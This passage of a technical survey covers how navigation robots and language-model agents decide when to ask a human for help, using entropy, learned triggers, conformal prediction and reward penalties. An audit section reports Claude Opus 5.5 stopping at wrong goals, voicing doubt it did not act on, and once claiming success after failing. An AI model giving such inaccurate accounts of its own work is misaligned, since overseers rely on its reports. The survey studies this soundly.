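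The last column shows that the entropy detector asked in about as many episodes with detailed instructions as with short ones, so it didn't detect whether the instruction left anything out. The missing-piece detector asked three times as often with short instructions as with detailed ones. In this report's terms, the missing-piece detector responds to ambiguity, while entropy reflects both ambiguity and ignorance.

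Entropy did even worse with HAMT. The entropy detector asked for help in roughly half of the episodes, but SPL was 38.4%, barely above the 37.7% average of HAMT's two unaided scores. Abraham and colleagues attribute this to HAMT making its mistakes with high confidence, which leads the detector to mark those steps as safe.

Their own missing-piece detector has weaknesses too. They judge detectors mainly by how close precision and recall are to each other. By that standard its scores of 38% and 39% are nearly perfect, even though most of its requests came at steps where the navigator was about to go the right way. Asking at nearly every step gave a precision of 36%, so the detector was barely better than chance at picking out wrong moves with DUET, and it looks worse than chance with HAMT. This comparison is rough because each detector sent the navigator along different paths. The detector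 may also have partly learned to recognize short instructions by their style, which would be enough to make it ask more often in the right episodes, but not at the right steps.

### A second network that reads the image features

What the navigator sees can also signal trouble. Igbinedion and Karaman (2023), in *Learning When to Ask for Help*, started with a navigator that receives the exact coordinates of its goal and must find a route through the building. They froze it and trained a small second network to decide whether to continue or call an expert. This network's inputs are the navigator's internal summary of the camera image and the direction and distance to the goal.

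The second network learns from rewards for progress and arrival, minus a penalty when it calls the expert. It comes to associate some views with trouble even though no one labels any step as uncertain, which is why Igbinedion and Karaman call the estimate implicit. They also compute the margin between the probabilities of asking and carrying on, but they use it only within the penalty, which is smaller when the network is more confident in its choice to ask.

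The expert takes over the controls for a step instead of answering questions, so the equivalent of the ask rate is the share of actions the expert performs. In simulation, the expert was a shortest-path program. In houses from a different dataset, the navigator alone succeeded in 52.3% of episodes. With the expert performing 30% of the actions, it succeeded in 90.6%, a gain of 38 points. Removing the penalty more than doubled the expert's share, to 71%, but raised success by only about five more points, to 95.9%.

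They then tested the system, without retraining it, in a virtual copy of a university building, with a real person at a joystick. The person knew the building but not the routes. The navigator alone succeeded in 7% of 14 episodes and 9% of 100. When the person performed 23% of the actions, the success rate was 92.9%, consistent with 13 successes in 14 episodes.

That is an impressive result for a navigator that was nearly useless in this building by itself, but it rests on few episodes and on an expert who could see the goal's coordinates and the remaining distance. The main comparisons vary the penalty rather than the signal. They show that part-time control works very well, but they don't establish whether image features are better than entropy, or even a fixed schedule, for deciding when to hand over control.

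### What a language model can report about itself

Many recent navigators run on general-purpose multimodal models, and the navigators' designers often have access only to the text these models produce. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compares the available uncertainty signals by the access and resources they require. Three of these signals suit a navigator.

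The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) it might write next. Reading these probabilities takes almost no extra computation, and the formulas for entropy and margin apply unchanged, but many commercial providers don't expose them. The probabilities are also assigned to wording rather than moves, so although "turn left" and "take the door by the bookcase" may be the same move, the model divides its probability between them. If the model reasons in writing before it acts, its doubt may appear in the reasoning. Once it has written "so I'll take the left door", the word "left" in its command is nearly certain.

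With repeated sampling, the navigator queries the model several times about the same situation and counts the answers. If ten runs give five lefts, three aheads and two rights, the estimated probabilities are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This works with any model but requires many more calls. Zhou and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 needed a median of 25 calls and 14 cents per route, so taking ten samples at each decision would require around 250 calls and cost more than a dollar. Someone also has to decide which answers count as the same move. Lin and colleagues point out that, for actions, this depends on the goal as well as the words. And if the model mistakes the study for the bedroom in all ten runs, the wrong answer gets an estimated probability of 1.

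The third option is to ask the model for its confidence along with its move. This takes little extra computation and works with any model, but models tend to give high, round numbers, and their reports can shift towards what the listener seems to want. *Uncertainty in Action* (Yu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested stated confidence with agents in the video game Minecraft. Step-by-step reasoning improved the agents' calibration, but they still had trouble recognising when they were uncertain, especially when they had to infer the best explanation for what they saw.

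Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. This is worrying for navigation because a late mistake leaves little time to recover. *CPNav* (2026) describes a related problem in object search, where navigators that accept a model's scores without question can follow an overconfident score towards a path they can't take.

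Even perfectly calibrated confidence at each step is not enough to determine how likely the navigator is to complete a route. Suppose it takes the right turn at 95% of junctions, reports 95% confidence each time, and follows routes with ten junctions. If its mistakes are independent, it completes about 60% of routes. If they all fall in the same few confusing houses, it can complete 95%. Its step-by-step reports are identical in both cases. Lin and colleagues found that errors along real runs are linked.

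### Reading the whole sequence

One response is to combine several measures of uncertainty instead of relying on one. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) does this for a robot arm in a toy kitchen rather than a navigator, but the method could transfer. The arm is controlled by a model that outputs movements as a sequence of tokens. For each token, *INSIGHT* records the entropy, how improbable the chosen token was, and two estimates based on the model's raw scores, one for uncertainty in the situation and one for gaps in the model's knowledge. A small network uses the whole sequence of these measurements for a step to predict whether the robot needs help.

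The network was trained in two ways. For step labels, a person marked every step in the recordings where the planned movement didn't advance the task. Episode labels recorded only whether the task succeeded, so the network had to learn which steps caused the failures.

On familiar tasks, the version with step labels judged 89% of steps correctly. A threshold on entropy alone, set to miss few steps that needed help, got 48% right because it called for help far too often. The version with episode labels was right 85% of the time when it asked for help, but it caught only 18% of the steps that needed it.

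In a separate analysis of timing, the step-label version asked for help at 47% of the steps in failed episodes and 5% in successful ones. The episode-label version asked at 11% and 1%, and its first request in a failed episode came later. The step-label version would probably suit a robot carrying something fragile. For a robot whose mistakes do little harm, the episode-label version may be less annoying, and it doesn't require anyone to label thousands of steps. The step labels also reflect one person's judgment of what counts as progress, so a high score partly measures agreement with that person.

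### Doubts that changed nothing

An uncertainty signal helps only if the navigator acts on it. The clearest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who audited Claude Opus 5.5's 18 failures in a run of 100 attempts. Nobody could answer the model's questions in that run, but it could look around or turn back.

In 11 of the 18 failures, the model chose a wrong object or route, or began an ever wider search, and never undid the choice. One instruction mentioned glass information panes. The model settled on the first glass display case it saw and walked along it until it faced the carpeted doorway it should have taken. Then it turned back to the case and stopped 9.5 metres from the goal, with 444 of its 500 actions unused. In 14 of the 18 failures, the right alternative appeared in the model's images.

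In 15 of the 18 closing messages, the model wrote that it couldn't confirm it had arrived. It wrote that it hadn't arrived in two, and claimed success in only one. After one failure it wrote, "I never actually saw a bathroom, so I'm not sure I reached the goal". But it turned back in only three episodes, each time too late, once with ten actions left. On another route, it followed a red carpet through six rooms, wrote partway through that it might have gone too far, but carried on. It stopped beside the wrong fire extinguisher, 34 metres from the goal.

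So the model expressed doubt but mostly didn't act on it. Most of the recorded doubt comes from the end of the episode, however, so it doesn't show that the model was unsure at the junction where it went wrong. A trigger based on doubt can prevent a wrong turn only if the doubt appears at the turn. To prevent a wrong stop, the navigator only needs to write its closing assessment before it issues the stop command, and ask for help if that assessment is doubtful. With this rule, the navigator would have asked for help in at least 15 of the 18 failures on these routes, often with hundreds of actions left to use the answer.

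The audit covers only failures, so it is unknown how many questions the rule would have produced in the other 82 episodes. If the model hedges after half of its successes, the rule would produce 41 unnecessary questions to catch 15 failures. If it hedges after a tenth of them, the rule would produce about eight, which most people would accept. Zhou and colleagues consider the model's stated confidence nearly worthless as a signal, since its hedges accompanied stops anywhere from 3 to 34 metres away. That conclusion seems premature without data on the successes. A separate run of Claude Opus 5.5 did the audit by reading the logs and images and sorting the failures, and no person has checked the results.

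Two of the failures had little to do with uncertainty about the route. In one, the robot got caught on a doorway, and the simulator reported every forward step as completed even though the robot hadn't moved. The model received the same view from step 87 to step 191.

Repetition of this kind is a warning sign that doesn't depend on the model's estimate of its own confidence. *GroundControl* (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole path for stalling, doubling back and detours, and tests whether the score separates failed episodes from successful ones. It sorts the episodes from least to most suspicious and averages the failure rate as more of them are included, so a lower figure means a better ranking. On long tasks with GPT-4o, random order gave 0.83, the path score 0.55, and entropy 0.90, which is worse than random. On short tasks with GPT-5-mini, entropy was almost as good as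 the path score.

The comparison favours the path score because that score uses the true distance to the goal, including how much of it the navigator had covered by the end, and success means finishing within a metre of the target. The "entropy" in this test also differs from the entropy at the junction. It measures how evenly the navigator used its eight possible actions over the episode, so a confident walk with many turns would score as uncertain. A navigator in an unfamiliar flat can't measure its distance to a goal it hasn't found, but it can compare its latest image with earlier ones, and a hundred nearly identical views are enough reason to ask for help.

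## Setting the threshold for asking with conformal prediction

Whatever measure of uncertainty an agent uses, it needs a cut-off to decide when to ask for help. Chi and colleagues tried several margins and then measured how often the navigator failed with each. With conformal prediction, the designer instead chooses an acceptable error rate first, then uses a set of solved examples to calculate the cut-off. Vovk and collaborators developed the method over several decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). The method works with any model that scores its options, even if the scores are poor.

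### From a score to a set of moves

The method starts with a *nonconformity score*, which is high when an action fits badly with the navigator's own prediction. The simplest version is

s(a) = 1 − p(a)

where p(a) is the probability that the navigator gives to action a. A door rated 0.9 scores 0.1, and a door rated 0.2 scores 0.8.

The designer then collects *calibration data*, which are n situations with a known correct action, and records the score of the correct action in each. A high score here means that the navigator thought the right move unlikely. The designer sorts these scores from lowest to highest and picks the one at rank

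k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. The score at that rank is the threshold, q̂. In a new situation, the *prediction set* contains every action that scores no more than the threshold:

C = { a : s(a) ≤ q̂ }

If the set contains one action, the navigator takes it. If it contains several, the navigator asks.

Suppose there are nine calibration episodes with one junction each, and the designer accepts an error rate of 0.2. The correct moves scored 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.19, 0.26, 0.34, 0.48, 0.72 and 0.91. The rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.72. A move stays in the set if the navigator gives it a probability of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

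When the navigator reaches the hallway that splits three ways, it gives probabilities of 0.5 to the left door, 0.3 to the corridor ahead and 0.2 to the right door. Their scores are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, so only the left door and the corridor stay in the prediction set. Because the set contains more than one option, the navigator asks the human to choose between them: "The left door, or straight on?"

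At a junction where the moves have probabilities of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, only the first stays in the set, so the navigator continues without asking, even if the 0.9 belongs to a study it has mistaken for the bedroom. Lowering α to 0.1 wouldn't prevent this. The rank would become 9 and the cut-off probability 0.09, which would include all three moves in the hallway, but the study door would still be the only move in its set. Conformal prediction limits how often such mistakes happen overall, but it can't identify the junctions where they will happen.

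### Where the error rate comes from

*Coverage* is how often the prediction set contains the correct action. The method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α if the calibration situations and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change how probable they are. Drawing them all at random from the same houses and kinds of request makes them exchangeable.

The proof relies on the new case being equally likely to be any one of the n + 1 cases, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains. In the example, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has an eight in ten chance of being among the lowest eight. If it is, at most seven of the nine calibration scores lie below it, so it can't exceed the eighth-lowest calibration score.

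Coverage stays at the level the designer set even if the navigator's probabilities are inaccurate. If the navigator often gives the right move a low probability, the calibration scores rise, which raises the threshold and enlarges the prediction sets. The navigator then asks the user more questions.

An error rate of 5% (α = 0.05) needs at least 19 calibration episodes. With only nine, the rank is 10 and there is no tenth score, so the threshold is infinite. Every move then enters every prediction set, and the navigator asks for help wherever it has a choice.

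The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that the designer might have drawn. If the target coverage is 80% and each set has only nine episodes, about one set in five gives a true coverage below 70%. With 400 episodes, coverage almost always falls within five points of the target. A designer can also build in a margin by calibrating for a lower error rate than the target. *CPNav*, the object-search system, has a target error rate of 30% but was calibrated at 25% on 500 episodes, which makes it 99% certain that the true error rate is no higher than 30%.

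### Robots that offer a choice

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. Its system, KnowNo, turns each decision into a multiple-choice question. Suppose someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. The language model writes four different next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then gives each letter a probability. Using letters keeps the model from dividing its probability among several wordings of the same action.

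If only one option remains in the set, the robot carries it out. If several remain, a person chooses among them, or stops the robot if the right one is missing. If the person always answers correctly, the robot can choose wrongly only when the set omits the right option, so 85% coverage gives a success rate of at least 85%.

Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps. In their first experiment, a simulated arm moved blocks and bowls in response to vague requests, such as one for "a few blocks". KnowNo came closer to the 85% target than any other method they tried.

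They then ran two main experiments with physical robots. In one, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences. In the other, a mobile robot picked things up from an office kitchen counter and put them in a drawer or the right bin. The main baseline, Simple Set, adds options from most to least probable until their total probability passes a set value. Ren and colleagues tuned that value so that both methods planned equally well in simulation, which makes the help rates comparable.

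| Task and target | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Decisions with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen counter, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo reduced help by 14 percentage points in both experiments, and Ren and colleagues report reductions of 10 to 24% across all their tests. It hit its targets impressively often, but the robot still often asked for help, including at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials. In the kitchen trials, the robot had the right plan 87% of the time but finished the task 76% of the time, because the guarantee applies to the plan and not to the grasp.

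The team also tried OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E and avoid A and B. Planning success stayed at 87% but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%, as the theory predicts for a worse model.

Most of KnowNo's tasks are manipulation, and even the mobile robot started in front of the counter. Its guarantee also assumes that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly. That assumption suits ambiguous requests, where the robot knows about both bowls and lacks only the person's choice. A robot navigating an unfamiliar flat may misidentify what is in a room, and its list of options can then leave out the correct one. Some later systems calibrate models that take images as input. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), for example, calibrates one that checks a robot's proposed actions. The paper's score penalises leaving out any suitable option, so the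 robot asks about all of them instead of guessing a preference the user never stated.

### Cutting needless questions

A help rate doesn't show whether the robot asked at the right times. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) therefore measures two kinds of mistake. The *over-ask rate* is the share of clear tasks on which the robot is unsure. The *overstep rate* is the share of the robot's confident choices that are wrong.

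Their method has the language model reason about a task before it rates the options. The model first receives 400 example tasks with the right answers and writes out why each one is right. When a new task arrives, the software finds the three most similar examples and puts their explanations in the prompt. The robot can then use conformal prediction on the resulting scores, or the model can directly name the acceptable options. The results below are for household tasks that involve safety, with GPT-4 and an 85% target for the conformal methods.

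| Method | Right option included | Help rate | Over-ask rate | Overstep rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

KnowNo was unsure on half of the unambiguous tasks. Adding the explanations nearly eliminated this while meeting the same target, so most of the needless questions came from poor scores rather than from conformal prediction itself.

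The high overstep rates are compatible with an 85% guarantee because the guarantee covers all tasks, including those where the robot asks for help. If a robot asks on 75 tasks out of 100 and gets all of them right, it can fail on 15 of the 25 tasks where it acts alone and still reach 85%. Probably the easiest mistake to make with the method is to assume that the robot is 85% reliable *when it doesn't ask*.

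Direct prediction did better than both conformal methods on almost every measure. It asked slightly more often than conformal introspective planning, but at better moments. But it offers no guarantee, and a designer can't adjust it to a chosen error rate. For a model this good at recognising unclear requests, the guarantee doesn't seem worth the drop in performance on familiar tasks.

Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, tried to reduce questions by training the model to produce smaller sets. Ordinary training rewards the model for giving the correct action a high probability. They added a penalty for any rival action that also makes it into the set:

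penalty = max(0, p(rival) − δ), if p(correct) ≥ δ

Here δ is the lowest probability that gets an action into the set, and the rival is the most probable wrong action. δ changes as the model learns, so the software recalculates it at intervals. The penalty applies only when the correct action is in the set, so the model learns which action is correct before it learns to narrow the set. An older penalty, designed for image classifiers, lacks this condition, and the model trained with it kept asking for help at every step.

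The tests used a small language model in a simple grid world, where it had to reach, pick up and move coloured objects. With a 95% target, the untrained model asked at every step. Ordinary training cut the ask rate to 12.7%, and adding the penalty cut it further to 9.7%. The penalty also raised the share of missions completed without a question from 41.2% to 49.8%. In 80 test missions with a different grid and different objects, it cut the ask rate from 11.7% to 6%.

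Ordinary training therefore produced most of the improvement, and the penalty added a useful amount. Lowering the coverage target reduced the number of questions by more. When Wang and colleagues asked for 85% coverage, the model asked for help at 1.0% of steps and completed 97% of missions correctly. With a 95% target, the same model had asked nearly ten times as often and completed 98.7%. The guarantee is only a minimum, and here the model far exceeded it.

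### Why calibrating single steps fails on a route

Pooling the steps from all the calibration routes and treating each as a separate example does not ensure 90% coverage over a whole route. Even if it gave 90% coverage at every step, the misses would add up over the navigator's chain of decisions.

Pooling steps doesn't even guarantee 90% coverage, because steps on a route aren't exchangeable. They share a history, long routes contribute more steps than short ones, and each turn determines what the navigator sees next.

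*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) measured how often the sets contained the correct move in new houses, using four navigators that follow route instructions. The sets were calibrated in houses the navigators had trained in. With α at 0.3, the pooled sets for the navigator DUET contained the correct move at 61% of steps, below the target of 70%. The average set had 1.0 moves, so DUET would almost never have asked for help.

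This happens because most steps on a route are easy. If more than 70% of the pooled scores are close to zero, the score at rank k is also close to zero, and only the navigator's top-ranked move can pass. The conformal threshold that Abraham and colleagues tried had the opposite problem and triggered too many questions.

### One score for each route

For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates whole sequences using the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct action along the way. Feliren and colleagues adapted this idea to navigation, where routes differ in length and the number of possible moves changes at every step. They called their method Episode-Normalized Conformal Prediction.

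They first adjust the score for how confident the navigator is at that step:

s(a) = (1 − p(a)) / (2 − p_max)

Here p_max is the probability of the navigator's most probable move. In the hallway with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divisor is 1.5, and the scores become 0.33, 0.47 and 0.53. At the junction with 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, the divisor is 1.1, and the scores become 0.09, 0.85 and 0.87. The division never changes the order of the moves, but it brings more of them below the threshold when the navigator is unsure.

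Each calibration route then gets one score, the highest that any correct move along it received. If the correct moves at three junctions scored 0.09, 0.47 and 0.20, the route's score is 0.47. The ranking works as before, but with routes instead of junctions. If the eighth-lowest score among nine routes were 0.60, all three moves in the hallway would pass, whereas only two passed when each episode had one junction.

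The coverage proof adds one step to the earlier one. The formula turns each route into a number in the same way, so if the routes are exchangeable, their numbers are too. The new route's number therefore has a chance of at least k/(n + 1), and so at least 1 − α, of being no higher than the threshold. That number is the highest score of any correct move on the route, so if it is no higher than the threshold, every correct move is in the set for its step. The steps within a route can depend on one another in any way, because the proof only requires whole routes to be exchangeable.

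The price is larger sets. The table compares the two methods in new houses, using the simple score as the starting point for both.

| Navigator and α | Pooled steps: coverage per step | Pooled steps: moves per set | ENCP: coverage per step | ENCP: moves per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET, 0.1 | 85.4% | 2.6 | 96.5% | 6.7 |
| DUET, 0.2 | 72.9% | 1.4 | 93.6% | 6.1 |
| DUET, 0.3 | 60.8% | 1.0 | 89.7% | 5.2 |
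| HAMT, 0.1 | 88.3% | 2.4 | 94.3% | 3.8 |
| HAMT, 0.2 | 72.6% | 1.3 | 88.8% | 3.1 |
| HAMT, 0.3 | 60.8% | 1.0 | 82.5% | 2.3 |

One hard junction determines a whole route's score, and the resulting threshold also applies at easy junctions. At an error rate of 0.1, DUET's sets contain 6.7 moves on average. In KnowNo's experiments, a person could choose between two bowls, but asking someone to choose among seven places is barely better than asking for directions. Feliren and colleagues also trained a small network to calculate how much to adjust each score, which made the sets larger on all four navigators without consistently improving coverage.

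### What the questions achieved

Feliren and colleagues then let DUET ask for help in a simulation. It asked whenever its set contained more than a certain number of moves, and the simulated helper replied with the correct move, which DUET carried out.

| DUET asks when the set has | Ask rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 moves | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 moves | 32.3% | 91.1% |
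| More than 1 move | 68.7% | 98.8% |

On a route of six decisions, these ask rates mean roughly one question every two or three routes, two questions per route, and four per route. Raising the ask rate by ten points added about nine points of success at first, then five or six, and finally two. These shrinking gains suggest that set size gives some indication of where help is needed, although there was no comparison with a navigator that asked at random at the same rates.

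Set size may also partly measure how many options the navigator has. DUET can choose any place it has seen but not yet visited, so its list of options tends to grow as it explores. A set of more than 15 moves could mean that the navigator is unsure which move to make, or just that it has been walking for a while in an open building. Both may be decent reasons to ask for help.

The coverage guarantee has little bearing on the middle rows of this table. If DUET asks only when more than eight moves survive, it takes its own top choice when eight or fewer do. The guarantee covers only whether the correct move is among them, so DUET can still pick a wrong one. Coverage leads to success only if the navigator asks whenever more than one move survives, as KnowNo does, which here means asking at two out of three steps.

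Even there, the result depends on a helper that never makes mistakes. The simulated helper had access to the whole map and the goal. A person who gives the right direction 90% of the time would answer four questions in a row correctly on only 66% of routes, though the navigator could recover from some of the errors. KnowNo's guarantee also depends on a reliable helper, which Ren and colleagues list as a limitation.

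A human helper might do better if shown the prediction set. In a randomised trial reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. This is encouraging for questions with two or three options, but less relevant to ENCP's simulation, where the helper didn't choose from the set. How people use such sets is still poorly understood, according to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025).

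The limits of 15 and 8 are another weak point. The team tried a range of limits on the same episodes used to report success, so the table shows what was possible on those routes, not what a designer would get by choosing a limit in advance. A limit also doesn't carry over between navigators. HAMT's sets average 3.8 moves and DUET's average 6.7, so a limit of 8 would presumably trigger far fewer questions from HAMT.

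New buildings are a more serious problem. When Feliren and colleagues drew calibration and test routes from the same pool, whole-route coverage averaged within 0.2 percentage points of the target over 300 random splits. When they calibrated in familiar houses and tested in new ones, whole-route coverage fell below the target in five of the six combinations of navigator and dataset. Coverage per step stayed above the target throughout, but that is a weaker standard. If each step on a six-decision route has 96.5% coverage and the misses are independent, the whole route has only 81%. Calibrating in houses where the navigator trained probably makes the threshold too strict, because the navigator gives correct moves higher probabilities there. Recording calibration routes in houses where it did not train would be an improvement.

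Help can also take the navigator to places it might never have reached alone, where what it sees may not resemble the calibration routes. Ren and colleagues address this by calibrating on sequences in which every earlier action was correct. As long as the prediction set contains the right action, the robot either takes it or learns it from the person, so it stays on the kind of path that the calibration covered. DUET with a limit of eight doesn't have this protection, because it will sometimes take a wrong turn without asking. Feliren and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't extend to the assisted routes.

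### When no move survives

A prediction set can also be empty if every move scores above the threshold. ENCP then uses the navigator's top-ranked move. In *CPNav*, an empty set makes the robot turn back.

This system searches for an object of a given category and never asks a human for help. At each step, the software proposes several collision-free moves. A general-purpose model rates each move and how promising the whole view is, and the product of the two ratings is the move's score. To calibrate the threshold, the team let the robot search in 500 simulated episodes. Among the paths to the object in each episode, they chose the one with the highest minimum score and used that minimum to represent the episode, much as ENCP uses the worst step. The resulting threshold removes moves that score below 0.06. If no moves remain, the robot returns to an earlier point and takes the best move it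 hasn't tried.

Over 200 simulated episodes, success rose from 81.0% without the threshold to 86.0% with it, and the average distance walked fell from 35.4 to 29.2 metres. The threshold improved success most when the robot had little time, raising it from 60.3% to 73.0% when the robot had 50 steps instead of 200. In two real apartments, success rose from 66.7% to 83.3%, which is only four more successes in 24 trials.

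The formal guarantee is much weaker than these figures. It is 70% success in simulation and 55% in the apartments, and it holds only if the proposed moves include a path to the object, the robot executes them reliably, and it has enough steps to try every surviving branch. The guarantee for the apartments also requires that they be exchangeable with the simulated homes, which is doubtful. The improvement looks real, but it probably comes from abandoning bad branches early rather than from the exact error rate.

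Claude Opus 5.5 mostly failed to turn back in the audit by Zhou and colleagues. A calibrated threshold makes turning back automatic. The same signal can instead trigger slower reasoning, as in Wu, Wen and colleagues' *CovNav* (2026), or a hand-over to a larger model, as in *CLASH* (2025). It could also trigger a question to a person. In the hallway, where two moves survive the threshold, the navigator needs to ask which to take, but when no moves survive, it should ask whether it is in the right part of the building.

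## Training an agent to know when to ask

A threshold is only as reliable as the uncertainty score it uses, so a designer can instead train the agent to decide when to ask. With imitation learning, a teacher marks the steps at which the agent should have asked for help, and the agent learns to predict those marks. With reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward for reaching its goal and a penalty for each question, and it learns by trial and error when asking increases its total reward.

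Researchers developed most of these methods between 2018 and 2022, using agents much weaker than today's. The success rates from those years are mainly of historical interest, but the comparisons within each experiment are still useful.

### A teacher with a map

Shrivastava and colleagues trained VISITRON to ask for help at the points where people had asked. Nguyen, Dey and colleagues instead used a program as the teacher in *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (2018). During training, the program tracks the agent and has access to the shortest path to the goal.

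In the VNLA task, the agent gets a request such as "Find a pillow in one of the bedrooms". It jumps between fixed viewpoints and succeeds if it stops within two metres of a matching object. It asks for help by sending a signal with no other content. The simulated helper looks up the next four actions on the shortest path and puts them into words, such as "turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left". The agent then has to follow these instructions itself.

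The agent has a limited number of requests, B, for each task:

B = τ · T / k

Here T is roughly the number of actions the task should take, k is the number of actions in each answer (four), and τ is the share of the walk that answers can cover (0.4). A task of 20 actions therefore allows two requests. If B isn't a whole number, the software rounds it up or down at random so that the result equals B on average.

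The teacher marks a step "ask" in any of these cases:

- The agent is more than eight metres from the shortest path.
- Its move probabilities are nearly even, with an entropy within 1.0 of the maximum.
- It has stayed at the same viewpoint for nine steps.
- It has at least as many requests left as steps.
- It is at the goal but its most probable action is to walk on.

A small network learns to predict the teacher's marks without access to the map. Its inputs are the camera image, the number of requests left, and the navigator's internal state and move probabilities.

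If the helper says "turn left" during training and the agent turns right, the shortest path from its new position no longer matches the answer. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this mismatch by letting the teacher steer for four steps after every answer, so the agent always sees the words together with the correct moves. But the agent then never practises recovering from an answer it has misunderstood.

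The table gives success rates for agents with the same budget, except for the one that never asks.

| When the agent asks | Familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| At every step from the start, until the budget runs out | 40.3% | 20.0% |
| At random steps | 43.0% | 25.1% |
| When the learned trigger fires | 52.1% | 34.5% |
| When the teacher says so | 52.3% | 35.0% |

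This experiment includes a comparison with random asking, which Chi and colleagues' experiment lacked. In new houses, help at random moments added about 19 points, and help at better-timed moments added another nine. Some of those nine points may come from better navigation rather than better timing, though, because each navigator trained with the asking rule it used in the test.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the teacher with some rules removed. The three rules that don't need a map (even probabilities, standing still and spare requests) gave 35.5% in new houses, slightly more than all five together. The two that need the map gave between 5.6% and 8.8% by themselves, depending on the distance limit, about the same as never asking. The agent could have checked the three useful rules itself, without a teacher or training.

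Their explanation is that the navigator has memorised its training tasks by the end of training and rarely makes mistakes, so the teacher rarely marks a step as "off the path". The network learns to ask rarely, and it still asks rarely in new houses, where the navigator often makes mistakes. This is a general weakness of imitation, because an agent that imitates a teacher also copies how often the teacher asked, even if that rate suited only the training houses. Training the trigger in houses that the navigator hasn't memorised should reduce the problem.

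### Marking the steps afterwards

In *Help, Anna!* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2019), the teacher waits until the episode is over, then uses the whole path to mark whether the agent should have asked for help at each step. A teacher judging during the episode can't know whether an agent that has wandered off will find its own way back.

Their task, HANNA, places simulated assistants around the house, and the agent can ask for help only when it is near one. Each assistant has directions for only certain routes. It replies with a human-written instruction for one of those routes and a photograph of the place where the agent should leave that route. Following the instruction brings the agent closer to the object but may not take it all the way.

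The teacher marks a step "ask" if the agent never got closer to its target afterwards, or if its move probabilities were close to even and its top choice was wrong. The teacher does not mark the step if the agent had already asked at the same spot. The agent also learns to predict which of these conditions hold, so it can give a reason for its request.

Navigators in unfamiliar buildings often return to a junction and make the same mistake again. Nguyen and Daumé discourage this with an extra term in the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

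loss = −log π(a\*) + α · (average of log π(a) over earlier mistakes here)

Here π(a) is the probability that the navigator gives to move a, a\* is the correct move, and α sets the strength of the extra term. Lowering the loss raises the probability of the correct move and lowers the probability of any wrong move the agent has already tried at this spot while following the same instruction.

In new houses, the extra term reduced repeated mistakes from 25% to 18% of steps. Requests at places the agent had already visited fell from 40% to 21% of all requests, and the success rate rose from 43% to 47%.

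The comparison with simpler triggers came out like this:

| When the agent asks | Familiar houses: success | Familiar houses: requests per task | New houses: success | New houses: requests per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 17.2% | 0 | 8.1% | 0 |
| At random | 82.7% | 4.3 | 37.1% | 6.8 |
| Every five steps | 87.4% | 3.4 | 34.4% | 7.1 |
| When the learned trigger fires | 88.4% | 2.9 | 47.5% | 5.8 |

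In familiar houses, a fixed schedule did almost as well as the learned trigger. In new houses, the learned trigger beat every other rule by at least ten points, with fewer requests for help.

Understanding the answers mattered more than knowing when to ask. When Nguyen and Daumé had the agent follow instructions perfectly, success in new houses rose from 47% to 84%, and requests fell from 5.8 to 3.2. An agent that misreads directions gets lost and has to ask again, so frequent requests can be a sign of poor comprehension rather than poor training in when to ask.

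### Charging for questions

All these teachers rely on someone's idea of when an agent needs help. Singh, Weihs and colleagues (2022), in *Ask4Help*, object that such rules may not suit the agent that has to follow them. Reinforcement learning does without the rules. In its simplest form, the agent tries to maximise this return:

R = S − c · N

S is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, N is the number of questions it asks, and c is the penalty per question.

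Suppose a route has six junctions. The agent takes the right turn 96% of the time at five of them but only 60% of the time at the sixth, and any wrong turn means failure. The helper is always right. If the agent never asks, it succeeds with probability 0.96⁵ × 0.6 = 0.49. Asking only at the hard junction raises this to 0.96⁵ = 0.82, and asking at all six raises it to 1. The average returns are:

| Charge c | Never asks | Asks at the hard junction | Asks at all six | Best choice |
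|---|---|---|---|---|
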